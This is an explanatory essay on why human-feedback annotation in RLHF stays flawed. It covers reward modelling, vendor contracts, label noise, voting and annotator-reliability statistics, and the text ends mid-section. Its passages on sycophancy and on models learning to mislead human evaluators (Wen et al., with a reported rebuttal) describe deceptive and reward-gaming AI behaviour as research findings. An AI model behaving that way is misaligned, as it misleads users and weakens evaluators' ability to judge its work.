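# Why well-funded AI companies still have annotation quality problems in human feedback

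## How human feedback is bought, and what fixing it would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Companies use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as the clarity of an explanation or the tone of a refusal. The people who make the judgements are annotators, also called raters or labellers. Many work through vendors, firms that recruit and manage them for AI companies.

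Annotators overlook errors, favour answers that sound confident, and disagree with one another. Researchers have known about some of these problems for years. AI companies already spend millions of dollars on human feedback and could spend more, but whether that would help depends on what they get for the money and on what counts as a correct judgement.

### From a choice to a behaviour

Meta's report on its chat model, *Llama 2* (2023), describes the process. An annotator writes a prompt, two variants of the model each answer it, and the annotator picks the better answer under written criteria. The annotator also marks how much better it is, on a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". The recorded choice, called a preference label, does not certify that the chosen answer is correct. Nathan Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook *Reinforcement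 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that both answers may be wrong, since the annotator only has to prefer one to the other.

Annotators cannot judge every answer that a model gives during training, so the company trains another model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Engineers take a copy of the chat model and swap the part that predicts the next word for a part that outputs a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a ranking. If answer A has the score *r*(A) and answer B the score *r*(B), then

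$$P(\text{annotator picks A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula puts the chance that an annotator picks A at about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a 3-point lead for A gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give about 73%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B, so an unexpected label shifts the scores more than an expected one. The formula has no term for the annotator's reasons. If 60 of 100 annotators pick the longer of two equally useful answers, the best-fitting scores put the longer one ahead by about 0.4, the same gap as if 60 had found it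 more useful.

In the last step, the chat model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody reads most of these answers. Any trait that earns a high score becomes more common, including traits that no annotator meant to reward.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained fifteen successive versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The twelfth version won 70.7% of its comparisons when scored by a reward model trained on user conversations, while successful versions typically won 50 to 65%. In a live test, though, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The new version also used far more emoji.

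Companies still train models this way. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) fitted a reward model to human preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. Other teams buy no new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, takes its scores from an openly available reward model, so it also inherits any faults in the data behind that model. Lambert notes that the largest companies' split between human labels and labels from other models is not public.

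### What a contract buys

Lambert, who commissioned human data when he worked at the AI company Hugging Face, has published an unusually frank description of how companies buy it. A company first has to find a vendor that will take it on. Vendors can organise only so many capable annotators at a time, and they give priority to customers with large budgets or well-known names. After signing, the two sides agree on the guideline, a long document of written instructions on what annotators should prefer, full of corner cases and priorities. The buyer therefore commits its money before it has finished specifying what it wants.

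The labels arrive in weekly batches. In Lambert's example, a small contract of about $500,000 runs for six weeks. The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks on calibration, narrowing down the goals and the method, and the buyer expects to throw away a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. By week four or five, the labels should visibly improve the model.

A team new to the work may lack the training software to turn labels into better results, but its contract still obliges it to keep collecting judgements of answers from a model it has doubts about. Postponing is difficult because vendors plan their workforce weeks or months ahead. Some customers have also had to threaten legal action to get the data they had contracted for. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of these labels probably never reach a final model, and he treats that as a normal cost of the business.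 In *Lecture 8*, he adds that the industry has since become far more complex, so the six-week contract is best read as the simplest case.

Labels also become less useful as training changes the model. Annotators judge answers from a particular model, and the reward model learns from their choices to tell apart the kinds of answer that model gives. As training continues, the model's answers begin to differ from the ones the annotators judged, so companies want on-policy data, meaning labels on answers from the model in training or a close predecessor. OpenAI researchers described the problem early, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and dealt with it by sending annotators fresh answers throughout training. The fresh labels were important for summarising text but made little difference for a simple change of style.

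Nie and colleagues measured how quickly labels become outdated. They trained a new reward model each time a batch of labels came in, and tested every reward model on every batch. The table shows how often each model agreed with the annotators about replies in finished conversations (guessing would score 50%).

| Reward model trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
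|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Within a month, the September reward model's accuracy on annotators' live conversations with the characters fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, erasing most of its advantage over guessing. Some of the drop may have come from Meta's changes to the questions it asked annotators during the project. Still, *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reports a similar figure from a different setting. A reward model trained on answers from several well-known chatbots agreed with human assessors only 56% of the time when tested on answers from the research team's own model.

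Old labels do no obvious harm. The December reward model did as well on the September batch as on its own, and the Llama 2 team mixed in public datasets about other models' answers without seeing any damage. But old labels cannot cover a new model's answers. A company that buys an excellent set of labels this year will have to buy more for next year's model and check again that the same faults have not come back.

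### Four kinds of defect

A labelling defect is any difference between the labels and what the company wants them to record. These defects come in four kinds, which need different fixes.

Random errors are mistakes that differ from one annotator to the next. For example, a tired annotator comparing two recipes may not notice that the longer one leaves out the oven temperature. A colleague would notice, but would make a mistake on some other item. These mistakes are more likely when the two answers are close, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that labels on very similar pairs can become noisy and expensive.

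Systematic bias is a mistake that many annotators make in the same direction. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which annotators ranked replies to users who had written about self-harm. Some favoured replies that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which is no help to someone in another country. Another systematic bias is a preference for confidence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an annotator may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

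Some items have no single right answer. In his lecture, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better. Two careful readers can disagree without either being wrong, but the reward model has to give each poem one score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the score depends on who judged and how the engineers combined the results.

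Finally, the guideline itself may be wrong. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An annotator who preferred a helpful answer with a false statement in it may have followed the training guideline perfectly. OpenAI acknowledged the mismatch and had reasons for it, including the risk that a model trained to refuse some requests would start refusing innocent ones. But if the evaluation guideline describes what the company wanted, then the training labels were wrong, and testing how carefully the annotators worked would not have revealed the problem.

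In practice it can be hard to tell which defect is responsible. Mu and colleagues trace the hotline choices to instructions that didn't cover the case, which left annotators to rely on their own assumptions. The bias was the annotators', but a sentence in the guideline might have prevented it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) likewise links some of that model's unwanted behaviour to gaps in the instructions to labellers. Close pairs are also hard to diagnose. Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched annotators' choices on 80.7% of the pairs they had marked "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better/unsure". The lower figure could come from careless choices or from answers that really were equally good, and more careful annotators would help only if the cause was carelessness.

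### Whether money should be enough

The argument that money should fix all this is serious. If annotators make random mistakes, the company can ask several people about each item. If they share a bias, it can recruit different people or train the ones it has. If the guideline is flawed, it can rewrite the guideline and collect the labels again. Mu and colleagues call relabelling expensive and time-consuming. That is a strong objection for a university laboratory but a much weaker one for a company with billions of dollars to spend.

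There is also evidence that careful buying works. The Llama 2 team's results improved notably when it set aside millions of ready-made example answers from outside datasets and instead used 27,540 that it had commissioned through vendors. It also found that the choice of vendor could markedly affect the finished model. The team later collected more than 1.4 million preference comparisons, and its reward models were still improving as the data grew.

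Nie and colleagues describe repairs to specific faults. Their model often answered Hindi speakers in English, and the reward model was biased towards English replies. They collected extra preference pairs to correct the bias and built training examples from failures in live use. On a deliberately hard test, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. The twelfth version used too many emoji, so they changed the guideline and the mix of data, and emoji use fell over the next three versions.

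Critics of RLHF in the AI safety field hold the opposite view, arguing that human judges make predictable errors even when they are well paid, because the errors come from how people read and judge and have little to do with effort. If so, spending more on the same kind of judge would produce more of the same errors. These critics can still accept that better engineering and more capable models may remove many of the failures that users see today.

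The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, makes a comparable concession. It does not call any of the difficulties impossible in principle, given a century and unlimited retries, but argues that people are not on course to solve them in time. The list is about systems much more powerful than a chatbot that overuses emoji, but it helps clarify the disagreement here, which is about what spending achieves under real deadlines and does not require either side to claim that perfect labels are impossible.

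The Hindi repair shows what a fix requires. Meta had a standard to measure against, since anyone who reads both languages can tell whether a reply to a Hindi message is in Hindi. It also had a reason to act, because the failures were appearing in a live product whose success it measured by usage. With both in place, Meta only had to pay for the right labels.

Every fix needs a standard and a reason to act. The standard is the company's basis for calling a label wrong, and it can be a known correct answer, a verdict experts agree on, a later outcome, or a guideline the company is prepared to stand by. The company has a reason to act if it expects the defect to cost it more than the repair would.

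A company can pay for more labels, better annotators, review of the labels, and help from models in producing or checking them. Sometimes this supplies the missing standard. For a higher fee, for example, a doctor can settle a medical point that an ordinary annotator would have to guess at. But no purchase supplies a standard for the goldfish poems, and a hundred poets would probably split their votes. In the case of the InstructGPT guideline, someone at the company had to decide whether truthfulness or helpfulness came first. Until then, better annotators would only have applied the existing order of priorities more faithfully.

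## Which errors disappear when more labels are bought

A company can pay several annotators to judge the same pair of answers and keep the majority's choice, or pay for judgements on more pairs and let the reward model average over them. With either method, mistakes in different directions cancel out, but mistakes that most annotators share remain.

### What a majority vote does

Suppose each annotator picks the better of two answers 75% of the time, and one annotator's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. With three annotators, the majority is right if all three are right (0.75³, or about 42%) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.75² × 0.25, also about 42%). Together that makes 84%. For any odd number of votes *n*, when each annotator is right with probability *p*,

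$$P(\text{majority is right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The second column of the table below shows the formula's results for these annotators. The third shows its results for a pair of answers that misleads people, such as a confidently worded wrong answer next to a hesitantly worded right one, where each annotator has only a 40% chance of choosing correctly.

| Votes per pair | Majority right if each annotator is right 75% of the time | Majority right if each annotator is right 40% of the time |
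|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% |
| 3 | 84% | 35% |
| 5 | 90% | 32% |
| 9 | 95% | 27% |
| 25 | 99.7% | 15% |

Returns shrink even in the good case, where going from five votes to nine costs 80% more and gains about 5 points. In the bad case, each extra pair of votes makes the wrong result more likely.

A real batch contains both kinds of pair. If annotators are right 84% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs and 40% of the time on the rest, their average accuracy is still 75%, but the majority of nine votes is right on only 85% of the batch, compared with 95% in the table. With many more votes, accuracy falls toward 80%, because the majority is right on nearly all the ordinary pairs and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones. A company therefore can't predict how well voting will work from its annotators' average accuracy alone.

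The formula also assumes that annotators err independently, but people who work for the same vendor under the same instructions may make the same mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) illustrates the effect with a standard formula from survey statistics. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. Nobody has measured that correlation for preference labels, so 48 is only an example.

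### How much random error training can absorb

Companies do not need nine votes on every pair, because the reward model learns from thousands of pairs and random mistakes partly cancel across them. Suppose every label has the same chance ε of being reversed. If a share *p* of error-free judgements would favour answer A, the share of actual labels favouring A is ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*. With ε at 20%, a true preference of 80% shows up as 68% and one of 60% as 56%, so the better answer still leads, but by a smaller margin.

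Engineers who know ε can undo the shrinkage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the chat model on preference labels without a separate reward model. It replaces the usual penalty *L* for each label with

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label as recorded}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

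On average, the subtraction cancels the wrong labels' contribution. The correction works only if the error rate is known, below 50% and the same for every pair. At 50%, the labels are no better than coin flips, so the denominator is zero.

When opinion on a pair is nearly even and labels have random errors at a rate ε, a company needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to measure the preference as precisely as it could with error-free ones. That is 2.8 times as many at an error rate of 20%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. A rich company can overcome purely random errors by buying more labels, at least until the rate gets close to 50%. *CAPE* (2025) argues that annotators' disagreement puts a ceiling on preference training that more data cannot raise, but this is too strong for errors of this kind.

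Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the damage from wrong labels when engineers make no such correction. The three Google researchers trained a large model on real human preferences and treated its scores as the truth, so that they knew the right label for every pair. A smaller model then wrote pairs of summaries and pairs of chat replies. The researchers labelled the pairs by the large model's scores, made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong, and trained the smaller model on the result with DPO. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model's answer outscored the answer it gave before this training.

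When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm at 50%. This fits the arithmetic above, in which offsetting errors takes few extra labels when the error rate is low and prohibitively many when it is near 50%.

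The researchers tested random flips, mistakes that are more likely when two answers are close in quality, and the mistakes of an imprecise scorer. At equal rates, all three did about the same harm. Discarding every pair on which the large model was less than 80% confident improved the results for the second and third kinds, even though it removed more than half the data. It did not help with random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. Companies can't use this exact filter, because its confidence came from the same scores that defined the correct labels in the experiment.

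The experiment is good evidence only about random error. None of the errors in it favours a particular kind of answer, such as a longer or more flattering one. Any bias that the original annotators shared counted as correct, because the "truth" came from a model trained on human labels.

The error rate in practice is unclear. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts most real cases between 5% and 20%. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate of 19 to 37% for crowd workers, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human judgements from the AI company Anthropic. Some of what these estimates count as error may be differences in people's values. By the formula above, an error rate of 39% requires buying about seven times as many labels as a rate of 20%.

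*Optimal Transport* also notes that mistakes in preference data tend to cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts, which violates the assumption that every pair has the same error rate. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) simulated errors whose rate varied from item to item. With an average of 20% wrong labels, a model trained with ordinary DPO beat its starting version 68.7% of the time. With 40%, it did so 56.4% of the time. A routine check of accuracy on held-out labels can miss such damage. In one experiment in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), adding wrong labels lowered the trained model's win rate but slightly raised its accuracy at predicting held-out labels.

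Researchers have built many versions of DPO to cope with bad labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists several, including one that gives less weight to uncertain pairs and one that treats wrong labels as rare outliers. Methods like these can find a wrong label if it stands out from the rest, but a mistake that most annotators make does not.

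### Mistakes that annotators share

Confident wording causes a mistake of this sort. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models answer requests under hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowd workers with perfect approval records, who were told to look up facts, marked the errors in each answer. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error.

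| Style of answer | Crowd workers found an error in | Researchers found an error in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two groups rank the styles in opposite order. Crowd workers judged the authoritative answers the most accurate, while the researchers judged them the least accurate. Hiring more crowd workers would measure the wrong ranking more precisely. The researchers rated only about 60 answers per style, so the 4-point difference between their last two rows may be chance, but the gap between the two groups is far larger. Carelessness is also unlikely to explain the gap, because in a related test in the same study, when one of two answers came from a different request, workers rated that answer lower more than 97% of the time.

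Annotators also tend to favour answers that agree with the user. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the annotators' choices. Agreement with the user was among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance.

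In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and gave crowd workers two replies to a user who believed one of them. One reply corrected the user and explained why. The other defended the mistake, and the researchers had picked it from 4,096 attempts for its persuasiveness. Five workers judged each pair and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder. The model that Anthropic used to score answers when training Claude 2 had the same weakness, and rated the false reply higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

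Sharma and colleagues list pooling more people's preferences as one possible remedy. The voting table supports this for easy misconceptions, where most workers prefer the correction, but more votes would entrench the error when a misconception fools most workers.

Later studies have narrowed this account. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined HH-RLHF and two other preference datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was sound. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared preference data with the example answers that models learn to imitate at an earlier stage of training. Both contained sycophancy, and the preference data did not consistently contain more. A company could therefore remove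 all sycophancy from its preference labels and still produce a sycophantic model.

Even a small bias in the labels matters, because training can magnify it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) considers pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other is true. In its idealised model, training pushes the chat model towards whichever answer annotators favour on balance. More labels would only make the estimate of that preference more exact. The paper also conjectures that the bias is worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, which is how Meta collected its labels for Llama 2.

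A more alarming claim is that training on human approval teaches models to mislead the people who judge them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about long passages and programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes for each program. They were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language, and they earned more for correct verdicts. After the models were trained this way, evaluators approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate.

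| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests as reward | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators did not put in less effort. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers and wrote slightly more tests. In the first reading setup, they judged only 41.5% of all answers, right and wrong, correctly after the model was trained, which is close to the case in the third column of the voting table.

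This result is now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They call their empirical evidence partial, so they have not shown that the effect is absent. The safer reading is that nobody has yet shown it in an ordinary training process.

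Their criticism concerns the training, so it casts less doubt on the figures from before training. Even then, qualified people with a financial incentive to be right approved between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers. Wen and colleagues did not vary time or expertise, so their results don't show whether more of either would have helped.

### Correcting for length

The preference for longer answers is perhaps the best-known defect in human feedback. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that the answers annotators choose tend to be longer, and that RLHF turns a slight preference for length into a strong one. Hosking and colleagues found the same preference among their crowd workers, but only until the answers became repetitive.

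Companies can correct for this bias without buying any new labels. One approach adds a term for length to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{annotator picks A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B) + c\,[\ell(A) - \ell(B)])}}$$

Here ℓ is the length of an answer, and *c* is the strength of the annotators' preference for length. Engineers estimate *c* from the labels along with the scores, then leave the length term out when the reward model scores new answers. In the earlier example, where 60% of annotators picked the longer of two equally useful answers, length alone was worth about 0.4. If 70% pick the longer answer in another pair with the same difference in length, the total gap is about 0.85. Subtracting 0.4 for length leaves about 0.44, so about 61% would have picked that answer if both were the same length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists two other remedies: comparing models with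 length held constant and asking annotators to label style separately.

The example depends on knowing that the first two answers were equally useful. Longer answers sometimes win because they contain more of what the user needs, and engineers cannot tell from the labels alone how much of the preference for length is deserved. If they remove the whole effect of length, they also penalise useful detail. To separate useful detail from mere length, they need an outside standard, such as pairs of answers that experts have judged equally complete.

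Length is easy to measure because a computer can count words. Confidence is harder, since someone has to rate it or train a model to do so. Wrongly agreeing with the user is harder still, since detecting it normally requires knowing the correct answer.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) tests for bias without needing to know how good the work is. It has a model rate the same poem or mathematical solution twice, once for a user who approves of it and once for a user who disapproves. Because the text is identical, any systematic difference between the ratings is bias. The paper also builds reward models from a list of named behaviours and stops them from giving credit for any that its authors consider undesirable. Both methods require someone to identify the bias first, so a company cannot use them against a preference that nobody has noticed.

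Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several superficial features that each carry some information about quality. If a company stops rewarding length, training may push the model harder towards another, perhaps a confident tone.

Some of the excess length comes from the training algorithm rather than the labels. *CAPE* describes training algorithms that divide the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length. A long wrong answer then receives a smaller penalty per word than a short one, so the model learns to write longer wrong answers. Fixing this requires changing the algorithm, because the problem would remain even with perfect labels.

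### Tired or distressed annotators

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators who work for long periods under stress, or who read distressing material, may come to prefer different answers, especially ones that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Nobody has measured this possible bias, but because colleagues share these conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction.

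The paper's result is mathematical. If 20% of labels come from strained annotators, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer, annotators overall pick it 3 points more often, however many labels the company buys. For an evenly matched pair, this raises the comforting answer's reward score by about 0.12 relative to the other answer's. Training can then enlarge the effect. In the paper's idealised version of training, the odds that the model gives the comforting answer over the other rise by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple.

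The figures of 20% and 15 points are illustrative, and the paper does not claim that any such shift has occurred. Its evidence about working conditions comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have faced violent material, high quotas and little support. It is not known whether people who compare chatbot answers work under similar strain, or whether it changes their choices. The most direct test would check whether annotators' preferences drift as their exposure to distressing material builds up. This requires records of what each annotator read and when. Companies and their vendors may hold these records, but outside researchers usually cannot see them.

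## How to tell a good annotator from a bad one

A company that knows which annotators make mistakes can retrain them or stop hiring them, and then needs fewer labels to average out the remaining errors. To identify them, it has to compare each annotator's labels with other annotators' labels, an expert's, the same annotator's earlier labels, or answers it already knows, and this choice often matters more than the amount of checking.

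### Agreement between annotators

The simplest check gives two annotators the same items and counts how often they agree. Some of that agreement is luck, since two people flipping coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, removes the part that luck explains. If *P*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *P*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label, then

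$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators choose between answers A and B, and each picks A half the time. They would agree by chance on 0.5² + 0.5², or 50%, of pairs. If they actually agree on 73%, about the rate OpenAI reported for InstructGPT's annotators, kappa is 0.23/0.50 = 0.46.

Suppose two annotators label replies as safe or unsafe, and each says "safe" 95% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. If they agree on 92% of replies, kappa is only about 0.16. Out of 1,000 replies, each annotator marks 50 as unsafe, but they agree on only 10 of those. A company that wants to catch unsafe replies should worry about these two annotators, despite their 92% agreement.

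Agreement also gives a rough idea of accuracy. With two possible labels, two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Agreement of 73% then implies that each is right about 84% of the time.

A shared bias breaks the link between agreement and accuracy. Suppose that in one-fifth of the pairs the worse answer is longer, and both annotators always choose it. On the other pairs they are as accurate as before. Their agreement rises from 73% to 78% and kappa from 0.46 to 0.57, while their accuracy falls from 84% to 67%. A company that selected or trained annotators for high agreement would see this as an improvement.

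Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa between 0.41 and 0.43. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. The experts may have judged the arts reports less carefully, or it may have been less clear which report was better, and we can't tell which from kappa.

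The paper's practical upper limit of 71.4% for any model trained on these labels is too low. A model that always picked the report most experts prefer would match a given expert more often than a second expert does, because it would not add a second person's mistakes or unusual preferences. If all the disagreement came from independent errors, such a model would match a single expert about 83% of the time.

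### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Kappa describes a pair or a group. With at least three annotators, their agreement rates can also show which individuals are accurate, even if nobody knows the right answers. Suppose that each item has one right label, that the two possible labels are equally common, and that errors are independent. Ann and Ben agree on 74% of items, Ann and Cara on 58%, and Ben and Cara on 56%. For annotators with accuracies *a* and *b*,

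$$2 \times \text{agreement} - 1 = (2a - 1)(2b - 1)$$

The left side is 0.48 for Ann and Ben, 0.16 for Ann and Cara, and 0.12 for Ben and Cara. Multiplying the two figures that involve Ann and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is (2*a* − 1)² for Ann. If all three do better than guessing, her accuracy is 90%, and the same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 60% for Cara.

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a general version in 1979. It handles any number of annotators and labels, and not everyone has to label every item. It works as follows:

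1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Use these guesses to estimate each annotator's error rates. One annotator may call 30% of unsafe replies safe but only 5% of safe replies unsafe.
3. Recalculate how likely each label is to be the true one, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that the true label of item *i* is *t* follows from

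$$P(\text{true label of } i = t) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

Here π*ₜ* is how common label *t* is overall, *y*ᵢⱼ is the label that annotator *j* gave, and *C* is the estimated chance that this annotator gives that label when the true label is *t*. Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time picks A, while two who are right 60% of the time pick B. If both labels are equally common, the odds are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 for A against 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 for B. That makes A 80% likely, although a majority vote would choose B.

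How much Dawid and Skene's method improves on majority voting depends on how much the annotators differ in accuracy. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the two methods on 1,500 simulated items. Of the 12 simulated annotators, five were right 85 to 97% of the time, five 58 to 72%, and two 35 to 50%. Dawid and Skene's method recovered the true label 6 to 7 percentage points more often than majority voting. Without the two worst annotators, the advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points.

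*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a later method, GLAD, that also accounts for item difficulty. GLAD sets the chance of a correct label at 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. An annotator with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly labeling an item with an ease of 1, but only a 55% chance on one with an ease of 0.1. This makes the company less likely to mistake an annotator who was given hard items for a careless one.

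Both methods assume that every item has a true label and that annotators' errors are independent given that label. If most annotators share a bias, the methods can rank the best annotator last. Suppose 30% of pairs contain a confident wrong answer. Most annotators choose that answer 95% of the time and are right on 95% of the other pairs, so their true accuracy is 68%. One careful annotator is right 95% of the time on both kinds of pair. If there are enough biased annotators to determine the estimated labels, either method will put their accuracy at 95% and the careful annotator's at 68%, and a company that dismisses the lowest scorer will lose its most accurate annotator.

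Assuming a single true label causes a different problem on contested items. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to two datasets in which many people had rated the safety of the same chatbot conversations. The resulting labels differed from the actual spread of opinion. The paper notes that this does not make the raw spread correct, but a company that wants to know how divided people are should not start with a method that treats minority answers as mistakes.

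### Using reliability in training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's approach to training chat models. The method allows three true labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or the two are tied. An annotator's reliability score is their average chance of giving the correct label across these three cases, so random guessing would score about 0.33.

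The method first drops every pair whose most likely true label is a tie. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, it labelled 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% for ordinary averaging. The training step then weights each remaining pair by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. With the scaling constant set to 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and a three-to-two split among equally reliable annotators gets 0.51. Ordinary DPO would weight both pairs equally.

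Huang and colleagues tested the method with two open models and two datasets. The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests.

| Model and training data | Before training | Ordinary DPO | DPO with reliability estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MultiPref | 36.9% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 36.9% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
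| Qwen2.5 7B, MultiPref | 74.4% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HelpSteer2 | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant. Some gains with another training method, SimPO, were much larger. With HelpSteer2, for example, Llama's score rose from 6.1% to 26.1%, but the model was still worse than before any training. Reliability estimates can evidently limit the damage from noisy labels, but they do not guarantee that training on those labels will improve the model.

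The scores are also a weak basis for decisions about individual annotators. The average in MultiPref was about 0.65, and most of the annotators below 0.4 had labelled very few items, so their scores mainly reflected a lack of data. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so the researchers used each label's position in the list instead, which means a score may combine several people's work. Annotators who receive many ambiguous pairs could also score lower because the method, unlike GLAD, has no term for difficulty, although the paper argues that they are not unfairly penalised.

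### Having an expert check the labels

Instead of relying on other annotators, a company can ask an expert to label some of the same items. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out how many labels the expert would have to check. They describe each annotator by an effort level η (eta) between 0 and 1. An annotator with an effort of 0.8 judges 80% of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The chance that this annotator agrees with the expert is

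$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

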